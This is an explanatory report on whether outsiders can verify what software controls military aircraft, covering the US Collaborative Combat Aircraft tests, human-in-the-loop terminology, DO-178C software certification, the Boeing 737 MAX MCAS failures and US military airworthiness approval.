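# AI in Military Aircraft: Can Outsiders Verify What Controls a Plane Whose Avionics Are Secret?

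## What does it mean for AI to control a military aircraft?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in military aircraft is software that does work a pilot or crew used to do, such as choosing a route, holding formation, tracking another aircraft with sensors or proposing a target. Several air forces are testing uncrewed jets that fly on such software. The US Air Force has ordered two types into production under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which aims to fly uncrewed jets alongside crewed fighters.

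The AI software runs in the avionics, the electronics and code that handle flight control, navigation, sensors, communications and weapons. Armed forces keep most of this secret, since an opponent who knew how the sensors and software reacted could jam, mislead or copy them. Governments still make public commitments about what the software may do, above all that a human will decide when to use a weapon. "Control" of an aircraft includes several jobs, so whether a rival state, an ally, a treaty body or the public could check such a commitment depends first on which jobs it covers.

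### Three layers and one command

Control of a military aircraft can be divided into three layers. The lowest is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable and moves the surfaces on its wings and tail. Even a human pilot in a modern fighter works through this layer. The stick sends a request to a computer, which moves the surfaces and makes corrections many times a second. The next layer is mission autonomy, which decides where to fly, what to track and what to propose or do about a target. The last layer is weapons release, which means arming a missile, giving it a target and launching it.

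Any of these layers can use conventional code or a learned component. Programmers write conventional code line by line, and another programmer can in principle read it and work out what rule it applies. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation, and nobody wrote down the rule that connects its inputs to its outputs.

Suppose that an operator wants an uncrewed jet to intercept another aircraft. The command passes through roughly these stages:

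1. *Finding the target.* Radar, infrared sensors or a data link supply a track, which is a running estimate of where an object is and where it is heading. Conventional code can do the geometry. A learned component may judge what the object is.
2. *Giving the order.* A human picks the track and orders the intercept, from a ground console or from the cockpit of a fighter. Software could also pick the track, in which case the human's part shrinks to starting the mission.
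3. *Planning the intercept.* Mission autonomy turns the order into headings, speeds, altitudes and sensor settings. The planner may be hand-written code or a network that engineers trained in simulated fights.
4. *Checking the limits.* A simpler, trusted program may override the plan before it takes the aircraft into the ground or out of its permitted airspace, an arrangement that engineers call run-time assurance.
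5. *Flying it.* Flight control converts the plan into movements of the control surfaces. This is nearly always conventional code.
6. *Firing.* A human approves the shot, or software goes ahead under conditions that a human set earlier. Conventional code can then run the mechanical sequence: powering up the missile, passing it the target data, opening the bay doors if there are any, releasing.

Two American tests from 2026 handled these stages very differently. In April the Air Force Test Pilot School flew the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that serves as a flying laboratory, with an AI agent in the planning stage. According to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the agent took in live infrared data and directed the jet to intercept another aircraft in real time. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts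 in eight flights, all against a real T-38 jet, whereas previous AI testing had relied on simulated target data. The intercept ended without a shot once the agent had manoeuvred the aircraft into position. Kohler also reports that, in parallel tests on the same aircraft, engineers tested stricter safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, which belongs to the fourth stage.

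In the other test, in July, a YFQ-44A, the CCA prototype built by the defence company Anduril, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a "digital target", a simulated aircraft. According to an Anduril vice president quoted in Trevithick (2026), *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, the jet took off, Anduril's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. The operator's order is the only human act after take-off in that sequence. The operator may also have confirmed the shot in the last seconds, but we can't tell from this description.

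In its official account, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release one stays exclusively with a human operator. In the same account, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says the tests confirmed that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the pilot decides to release a weapon and the software then carries out the steps.

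How much the software decides depends on what "parameters" means, though. A pilot might specify one particular track for the next thirty seconds, or any aircraft of a certain kind inside a box of airspace for the next hour. In the second case the software would choose the target, and the jet would meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Air Force's promise about release suggests the narrow reading, and nothing in the July test contradicts it. But the phrase fits both readings, and switching between them might require only different settings.

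### Why "the aircraft is autonomous" is too coarse

The X-62 flew its own intercepts but fired nothing, while the YFQ-44A fired a missile on a human's order. Both can defensibly be called autonomous aircraft, but an inspector would learn almost nothing from that label about where to look. The companies also use the word loosely. When RTX (2026), the parent of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, announced a CCA flight in February, it described the same four hours in the air as "semi-autonomous" under the headline and "autonomous" in the text.

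A checkable claim about what controls an aircraft has to name a component and a function it can command. For example, "The mission computer can send the release signal to the missile without a message from the operator" is a claim about a particular processor and a particular connection. A claim about AI control also has to specify whether the component contains anything produced by machine learning.

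The word "can" makes the claim much harder to establish than a report of what happened. Observers who watch one flight in which the operator approved the shot learn that the aircraft can wait for approval, but not whether it would fire without approval with a different setting or software version.

Some of the usual terms are still useful if they describe individual functions rather than whole aircraft. *Automatic* and *autonomous* differ in how much the designers decided beforehand. An automatic system follows a fixed rule. For example, an autopilot set to hold 20,000 feet climbs when the aircraft is below that height and descends when it is above. An autonomous system receives a goal and selects its own actions, so an order to intercept may produce a hard left turn one day and a wide detour the next, depending on what the sensors detect. The boundary is blurry because a system with enough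 fixed rules starts to look as if it is selecting its own actions. An autonomous system also doesn't have to use machine learning. Programmers can write an autonomous route planner entirely by hand, while a neural network that only cleans up a radar picture is a learned component with no control over where the aircraft goes. An official who calls a jet "AI-enabled" may be referring to either kind of system.

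The terms for human control differ in what the system does if the human does nothing. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for approval before acting, while with a human *on the loop*, it acts unless someone intervenes. If the radio link fails, an aircraft that needs approval will hold its fire, but one that doesn't will carry on unless its designers made it stop.

One aircraft can have a human in the loop for weapons and on the loop for flying. In *Compliance by Design I* (2026), a commentary published by the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, the legal researcher Gerald Mako classes both Lattice and Shield AI's autonomy product Hivemind as human-on-the-loop. But he describes the software as only proposing an attack, which the commander then approves, and that is a human in the loop. The on-the-loop label fits the flying, where the software breaks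 a broad order into tasks and carries them out while the operator watches and can intervene.

Neither arrangement guarantees much human judgement. A person who approves every proposal within a second is still formally in the loop. Mako's sequel, the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), warns that operators may have to supervise several aircraft at a fast pace, and that people tend to over-rely on a machine's recommendations (automation bias).

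### Two meanings of verification

People who check claims about aircraft software call what they do verification, and so do people who check treaties. They are doing different things.

For an engineer, *software verification* means showing that software meets its requirements. Mako uses the word in this sense when it says that Shield AI's verification rests on simulation, automated tests and demonstration flights. In arms control, *compliance verification* means judging whether a state keeps its obligations, as when inspectors count another country's missiles. The engineer normally has the developer's cooperation, the code and the test records, and is looking for honest mistakes. The inspector is dealing with a state that holds all the evidence and may have reasons to cheat. Even a state that is complying with the treaty will have secrets to keep from the inspector.

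The standards also differ. Suppose a specification allows mission software to fire at any aircraft inside a marked zone, and the software does so without fault. Engineers could verify it, but a state that had promised human approval for each shot would still be in breach. Conversely, badly written navigation software with no connection to the weapons could fail every engineering test without breaking any promise about human control.

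When an air force reports that it has verified its autonomy software, a foreign government learns something about the software's quality and perhaps about the air force's diligence, but not whether a human must approve each attack. The engineers' records might well contain that information, but only the air force decides who sees them.

### The CCA programme in December 2026

The first phase of the CCA programme has two airframes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. The "Y" marks a prototype. The Vengeance first flew on 27 August 2025, according to *美空軍CCA新里程碑 YFQ-42A「復仇者」無人戰機完成內部彈艙AIM-120實彈射擊* (吳, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that the Fury first flew that October and that Anduril stressed the flight was semi-autonomous. Production orders for both aircraft came in June 2026.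 The Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). The article covers a test, which the Air Force announced on 30 November, in which a Vengeance launched an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay. The target was again digital. As with the Fury, the Air Force said that earlier flights with inert missiles had checked that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely.

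The Air Force buys the mission autonomy separately from the jets. It has paired Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software with the Vengeance and Shield AI's Hivemind with the Fury, which also flies on Anduril's own Lattice. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard that the US government owns, makes these pairings possible. It defines the interface between the autonomy software and the vehicle, so software built to the standard can connect to any aircraft that follows it. The Air Force takes the 2026 flights as proof that mission software "can be decoupled from specific vehicle hardware", as quoted in Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026). Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* advertises moving autonomy software between platforms in hours instead of months. Test crews have also changed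 the software in mid-flight.

A standard interface helps an outsider because it gives a definite place where the mission autonomy meets the rest of the aircraft, which any claim of the form "component X can command function Y" needs. The first question would be which weapon commands, if any, cross the interface. But a common interface does not determine what kind of software is behind it. One supplier could connect a hand-written planner and another a neural network, and both could send the vehicle the same kinds of message.

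Sidekick's flight in February 2026 is the simplest example of the software at work. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes it as the Vengeance's first semi-autonomous mission, with Sidekick connected to the aircraft's flight control system through A-GRA. UAS Vision's *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone with Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* reports that someone at the ground station console switched on the autonomy mode, and that a human "autonomy operator" sent commands directly to the aircraft, which carried them out for more than four hours. According to Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, these were high-level commands that Sidekick interpreted and executed while the operator kept the power to intervene. The human therefore chose the tasks, and the software worked out how to fly them. The flight probably didn't involve weapons, since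 Trevithick noted as late as July that nobody had yet seen a Vengeance carrying a munition, live or inert.

Later the same month, Hivemind made its first flight on the Fury, over the Mojave Desert. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that the software completed every test point needed to show full integration. This result concerns whether the software and the aircraft work together, not who was in charge.

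In a demonstration in early October, the orders came from a cockpit instead of the ground, as the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a single Fury in flight. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, relays the Air Force's description of the pilot as a "quarterback" who issued high-level tactical directives, which the Fury's autonomy software executed by performing dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, described the same event as airborne tactical command and in-flight control. "Control" here plainly means giving orders rather than steering, since the pilot was already busy flying a fighter. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) described a forerunner of the test a year earlier, in which an F-22 pilot used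 a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, another General Atomics drone. The level of detail in the October directives is not public, and an order like "go to that area and search" would leave much more to the software than "turn left now".

D'Urso reports that both CCA types had already flown beside crewed fighters during the summer of 2026, but the fighters were not controlling them. A photograph of the two flying together is therefore not enough to establish that the fighter controls the CCA.

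On 26 October two Furies flew together under Hivemind at the Nevada Test and Training Range, a flight the Air Force announced on 9 November. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), in the Greek magazine Ptisi, describes formation flight and coordinated air-combat manoeuvres beyond visual range, where opponents rely on sensors and missiles and never see each other. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) likewise credits Hivemind with enabling the formation and the tactics. Combat beyond visual range is newer for AI than close-range dogfighting, which AI systems now do routinely in mock combat according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

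The human's role in the October flight is less well documented. According to an AI-written summary printed above the Greek article, which carries its own warning about possible inaccuracies, a ground operator gave general instructions without continuous guidance. That would match the earlier flights, but the evidence is weak. With two aircraft, someone or something also has to decide which jet does what. If the software made that choice, an operator who ordered "intercept" might not have known which jet would end up in a position to shoot.

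*USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that the CCAs would next join a larger trial, Emerald Flag, where the Air Force can test how they work with crewed aircraft. On 1 December, 吳 still listed the exercise as upcoming and expected both types to take part that month. Until then, the public record of who does what comes from a handful of staged flights, most with one uncrewed jet in clear airspace.

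### Outside the United States

Turkey and Australia reached live firing before the United States. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma, an uncrewed jet in the same general class as the CCA, launched two Gökdoğan air-to-air missiles, one at a physical target drone. Later that month the Royal Australian Air Force and Boeing fired an AIM-120 from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, and the missile successfully engaged a jet-powered Phoenix target drone. As weapons tests, these went further than the American shots of 2026 because they used physical targets.

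The two firings are less informative about control. Trevithick names the missiles and targets in both but doesn't say who or what picked the track, planned the approach or approved the release. A destroyed drone is good evidence that the sensor, aircraft and missile worked together, but the result would have been the same whether a human approved every step or none.

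## How is flight-critical software certified and inspected in civil aviation?

Civil airliners are about the most favourable case for inspecting aircraft software, because a manufacturer can't sell an airliner without a regulator's approval, and the regulator can ask for the requirements, source code and test records. Military aircraft fall outside this system, but it shows how much an inspector can learn with legal backing.

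Nearly all developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a document that the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It isn't compulsory, and *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance on airborne software from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lets a manufacturer propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety. A developer who chooses DO-178C must meet every objective that applies to the software. An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the requirements are consistent with each other.

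### From hazard to software level

Before anyone writes code, safety engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed or acted when it shouldn't. Ground spoilers, for example, are panels that rise from the wings after touchdown to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. The aircraft needs more runway if they fail to rise, but it could drop out of the air if they all rise just before landing, which the engineers would probably classify as catastrophic.

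A safety assessment assigns software a level from A to E based on the worst outcome that a fault in it could contribute to. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that the level comes from this assessment, not from anything in the software itself.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
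| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much higher workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set amount |

Level C has almost as many objectives as Level A, but the evidence required to meet them differs. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit at each level. At Level D, the developer shows that the software requirements reflect what the aircraft needs and that the finished program meets them, but nobody has to examine the steps in between. Level C requires the detailed design and source code to be examined too.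 Level B adds a few objectives and a good deal of independence, meaning that someone other than an item's author has to check it. Everything Level A adds is meant to increase confidence in the same conclusions.

Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, says 33 of the 71 objectives at Level A need independence, while other published counts give 30. The change from Level C to Level B is clearer, since Holloway and Graydon list thirteen objectives that need independence at B but not at C.

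The levels are based on danger to the aircraft and the people aboard. Software at a low level has fewer records, and EASA doesn't count the source code of Level D software as part of the approved design. So an inspector concerned with something other than crashes, such as who can fire a weapon, couldn't assume that a scheme like this had produced the best evidence for the software they needed to check.

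### From requirement to code and back

Once the level is set, the developer writes five plans, for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The developer submits the certification plan to the regulator, and it serves as an agreement on what evidence the developer will produce.

The software team then refines the requirements in steps. Suppose the aircraft's designers ask for spoilers that deploy only on the ground, and only if the pilot has armed them. The team turns this into a *high-level requirement* that the spoilers deploy if signals show that the lever is armed and that either the left or the right main wheels carry weight. Next, the team designs the program's architecture and writes *low-level requirements* that are detailed enough to code from. One might be to ignore a wheel signal that lasts less than a tenth of a second. Programmers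 write source code to meet these requirements, and a compiler translates it into the object code that runs on the aircraft's computer.

The designers added the tenth-of-a-second delay, which nobody had requested, because wheel sensors flicker. DO-178C calls such an addition a *derived requirement*, and the developers have to report it to the safety engineers, because a delay in the wrong place could create a hazard that the original assessment missed.

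Traceability ties these steps together. Developers record links from each requirement down to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so that a missing function shows up as a requirement with nothing beneath it. The links also run upwards. Code that traces to no requirement may be a leftover, a mistake or a function that somebody forgot to declare. With records like these, an inspector who wanted to know whether a mission computer could send a release signal without a message from the operator could start at the signal and work backwards through every piece of code able to send it. (A trained neural network offers no such trail.)

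All of this evidence applies to one version of the software. Developers therefore label every version of every document and file, control changes, keep archives and make sure only authorised versions reach an aircraft. They also have to control the version of the compiler because, as Holloway and Graydon point out, a different one might produce slightly different object code from the same source.

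### Testing whether each condition matters

Engineers write the tests from the requirements because, if they worked from the code, they would tend to accept whatever it does as correct. They then measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that those tests exercised. Unexercised code may mean that the tests are too thin, that a requirement is missing, or that the program contains a function nobody intended. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives finding such unintended functions as one of the main reasons for measuring coverage.

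The strictest measure, which only Level A requires, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A *condition* is a single true-or-false input, and a *decision* is the whole expression that combines them. Tests achieve MC/DC if, besides giving every condition and every decision both possible values, they show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision independently of the others. The spoiler rule has the form "A and (B or C)", and four tests are enough:

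| Test | Lever armed (A) | Weight on left wheels (B) | Weight on right wheels (C) | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever but give different results, which shows that the lever affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the right wheels.

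Level B requires only that each decision come out both true and false, and tests 1 and 2 are enough to meet that requirement. But a faulty program that ignored the wheels and deployed the spoilers whenever the lever was armed, even in mid-air, would pass those two tests and fail test 3.

Even so, MC/DC doesn't prove that the logic is right. Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C". The spoilers would deploy whenever the right wheels carried weight, even with the lever unarmed. Yet this faulty code gives the correct answer in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. Only a test with the lever unarmed and weight on the right wheels would expose the mistake.

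Testing all eight combinations would catch it, and that is easy for three inputs, but the number of combinations doubles with each added input. An exercise by Hayhurst and colleagues uses an expression with 36 inputs, which has about 69 billion combinations. Testing them all would take almost 22 years at 100 tests per second, while MC/DC needs at least 37 tests. In Level A software from five airborne systems, about four in five logical expressions had a single condition, and only two expressions had 36 or more.

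### What an auditor looks at

An auditor can't read everything that this process produces. For many years the FAA organised its inspections around four "stages of involvement", which the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003) describe:

1. *Planning.* The auditor reads the plans and coding standards and judges whether following them would satisfy the objectives. The software level and the safety assessment behind it also come up here.
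2. *Development.* When at least half of the requirements, design and code is ready, the auditor checks whether the team is following its plans.
3. *Verification.* When at least half of the test data is ready, the auditor examines the test cases, results and coverage.
4. *Final certification.* With the final version built and tested, the auditor checks that the evidence is complete and that the team has dealt with the remaining problem reports.

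At each stage, auditors mainly check samples of the work. One auditor might follow a single requirement through the design, source code, object code, test cases and test results. Others might check the timing analysis, the test coverage of a few modules or the records of the developer's own quality staff. Auditors also interview engineers and watch tests. They record a failure to show compliance as a "finding" and a suggestion that the developer may ignore as an "observation".

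The four reviews were never a fixed rule, and the FAA has since loosened them further. A revision of the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) deleted part of the chapter on reviews to allow more flexibility. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the scope and number of reviews, "if any", depend on factors such as the software level, the novelty of the design and the developer's experience. The industry still uses the old names. For example, Rapita Systems' *DO-178C* (2022) calls the final review stage of involvement 4.

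Sampling is good at detecting general sloppiness but poor at finding a single oddity. If a tenth of the requirements have no proper test, an auditor who traces 30 of them will almost certainly notice. An auditor who traces 50 requirements out of 5,000 at random has a one in a hundred chance of picking any particular one. An experienced auditor will do better by going straight to the riskiest functions, but needs to know which those are.

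Developers routinely send the regulator only the certification plan, an index of the final configuration and a summary of their work. The regulator is entitled to see the rest but has to request it.

A separate inspection checks that the software on the aircraft is the software the auditors approved. Under the FAA's 2018 guidelines, inspectors confirm before an official flight test that the right files came out of the controlled library, that technicians followed the approved loading instructions and that the part and version numbers in the unit match the paperwork.

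Many of the people who do this work are private engineers, known as designees, whom the FAA authorises to carry out reviews on its behalf. One stated purpose of the FAA's own reviews is to monitor them. Designees often work for the manufacturer they are checking, so they know the product far better than a visiting official could, but the company that wants the approval also pays them.

### Why flight hours aren't enough

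Regulators set numerical targets for the failure of a system as a whole: no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, one hazardous failure in ten million and one major failure in 100,000. Nobody can fly software long enough to show, by counting failures, that it meets the strictest of these targets.

Assume that the software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failures in T hours is then e^(−λT). If T hours pass without a failure, the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

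e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion per hour takes about three billion failure-free flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would need 3,000 years to accumulate them. With no failures, the same fleet could support a rate of one in ten million in 30 years, and one in 100,000 in less than four months. A test programme of 300 failure-free hours supports a rate of only one in a hundred.

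Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure. The wait would be over a million years with one copy of the system on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

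Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to measure how much a program improves as engineers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. The calculation then depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish this at such low failure rates.

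In practice, past operating hours are weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Strictly speaking, an update makes a new program and restarts the count. The past hours also have to resemble the future ones, so a million hours of calm cruising are weak evidence about what the software will do when a sensor fails during take-off.

Ashmore (2014), writing from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Where it can be measured, he argues, developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli, whose argument is about failure rates below one in ten million per hour. Operating hours can be real evidence of reliability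 for a function with a looser target.

Approval of Level A software has to depend mainly on how the developers built and checked it. That is a weaker basis than the amount of paperwork suggests. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C and its supporting documents rarely explain why meeting a given set of objectives is enough. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were needed, but couldn't agree on why.

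Holloway and Graydon also noted that the process assumes safety engineers working outside DO-178C have assigned the right software level and written the right requirements. If the requirements are bad, a team can follow the guidance faithfully and still end up implementing bad requirements correctly. They published this in January 2018, nine months before the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

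Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. A flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by pushing the nose down, and did so again after the pilots had pulled it back up. The code worked as Boeing had specified, which was to rely on one sensor at a time and allow repeated activation.

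Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. The original version required both a steep angle and a high g-force to activate, so it would act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and it could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the g-force trigger no longer applied, and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees per activation.

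The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it anyway, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they didn't. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, had similarly found that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. This made it hard for anyone to see how the system had changed.

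Boeing caused some of this ignorance. In March 2016 its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot in 2022.

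The hazard assessment was also wrong. According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing checked this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but it didn't simulate the false sensor reading that would cause such a movement in practice and also set off several warnings. The crews of the two aircraft had to deal with the stabiliser movement and the warnings at the same time. Better coverage testing wouldn't have helped, because it would have confirmed that MCAS did what Boeing had specified.

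Delegation made these errors harder to catch. Since 2009, Boeing had held an Organization Designation Authorization, which let it choose and manage the employees who checked compliance on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to them as the project went on. According to the US House of Representatives' transportation committee's final report of September 2020, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency.

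The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The system now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree, activates only once per event, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column. Pilots have to train for it in a simulator.

Congress changed the certification rules the following month with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it inside a manufacturer, and it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating findings about a critical design feature. The manufacturer of a new airliner must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA could already have demanded every document about MCAS before the crashes, but the engineers who needed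 to ask didn't know there was anything new to ask about.

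## Who certifies military aircraft, and who checks the certifier?

Armed forces certify their own aircraft. The FAA's right to demand a manufacturer's documents doesn't extend to fighters or uncrewed combat jets. An air force is thus customer, operator and regulator, and outsiders can see its certification evidence only where national law, internal rules or an agreement between allies allows it.

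### Why civil rules stop at military aircraft

The exemption comes from the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Article 3 limits the Convention to civil aircraft and treats any aircraft used in military, customs or police services as a "state aircraft". An aircraft's status depends on its use rather than its design, so a Boeing 737 carrying airline passengers is civil, while the US Navy's P-8, a patrol aircraft derived from the 737, is a state aircraft.

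The EU regulation that governs EASA also excludes aircraft doing military, customs or police work, although a member state may apply parts of it to them. US law classes military aircraft as "public aircraft". The FAA doesn't certify their airworthiness, but they generally follow its air traffic rules in American airspace.

Article 3 still imposes two duties on states that fly military aircraft. They must get another country's permission before flying over it or landing there. This gives the host some leverage, because it could in principle ask about the software before letting an uncrewed jet in. States must also have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their own military aircraft.

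*Due Regard*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, notes that the phrase has no standard definition. In practice it means keeping clear of other traffic. American policy for military flights over the high seas has accepted several ways of doing this, including flying in weather clear enough to see other aircraft, staying in contact with a radar station, or carrying a radar good enough to keep the aircraft apart. An uncrewed jet has nobody aboard to see other aircraft, so it depends more on the other methods. But due regard gives a foreign government no right to inspect whatever the air force uses to meet this duty.

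### How the US Air Force approves an aircraft

The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) defines airworthiness as the ability of a particular configuration to "safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within approved limits. An aircraft needs an independent technical assessment and an approval before it flies. In the Air Force, the official who normally grants the approval is the Technical Airworthiness Authority, the director of engineering at the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. The process that the Department of the Air Force (2024) prescribed has five main steps:

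1. *Plan.* The programme's chief engineer describes the aircraft, its intended use and the evidence that the programme will collect. The technical authority approves the plan before the contract award.
2. *Certification basis.* The chief engineer lists the criteria that apply, taking them from a Pentagon handbook called MIL-HDBK-516C. The technical authority approves the list.
3. *Compliance report.* The chief engineer matches test results and analyses to each criterion and states where the aircraft falls short. Specialists working for the technical authority then make their own findings.
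4. *Risk acceptance.* For each hazard that an unmet criterion leaves behind, the chief engineer estimates how likely and how severe an accident would be. An official of suitable rank accepts the risk in writing.
5. *Approval.* The technical authority signs the approval, with any limits on how the aircraft may fly. The programme manager certifies that each individual aircraft matches the approved design.

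In *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, a 2017 briefing from the Air Force's airworthiness office, Mueller compares the certification basis to a high-jump competition. The criterion, which is non-negotiable, is that the athlete must clear the bar. The standard is the height of the bar, which may differ between a fighter and a tanker. The method of compliance is how the judges decide, whether by measuring the jump, watching it or accepting proof of an earlier one.

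Risk acceptance is the step that differs most from civil practice. Suppose a criterion requires that no single failure may stop safety-critical processing, but an uncrewed prototype has only one computer to do it. The chief engineer reports that the aircraft doesn't comply and could crash as a result. The programme proposes to fly it only over an empty test range, and an official accepts the remaining risk. The prototype then flies with full approval even though it failed the criterion. A civil manufacturer would normally have to change the design, show that it was equally safe in some other way or obtain an exemption from a regulator outside the company.

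Greater risks need approval from more senior officials. In Mueller's account, programme managers accept low and medium risks, the executives above them accept serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. These officials are mostly responsible for delivering the aircraft. The technical authority reviews serious and high risks beforehand but does not decide whether to accept them.

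The approval takes one of two forms. A *military type certificate* covers a design that substantially complies with its certification basis. A *military flight release* covers an aircraft that carries more risk than a mature design should, and lasts only for a temporary activity such as a flight test. Prototypes like the first CCAs would normally fly on a release, so approval to fly doesn't mean that a prototype met all the criteria.

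The technical authority is supposed to be independent. The Department of the Air Force's policy directive *Airworthiness* (2025) requires the airworthiness office to be "sufficiently independent" of programmes and operators to make objective assessments. But the technical authority works at the same centre as many of the programme offices that want approval. The separation resembles the one between Boeing's engineers and the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, except that no outside agency oversees it.

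The directive also lets commanders fly missions without a timely assessment if they take prudent steps to limit the risk. This exception is most likely to matter in war, when outsiders would most want to know what the software was doing.

### A handbook that programmes tailor

The Department of Defense's handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, is "for guidance only and cannot be cited as a requirement". Its criteria become binding on a programme when the programme selects them and the technical authority approves the selection.

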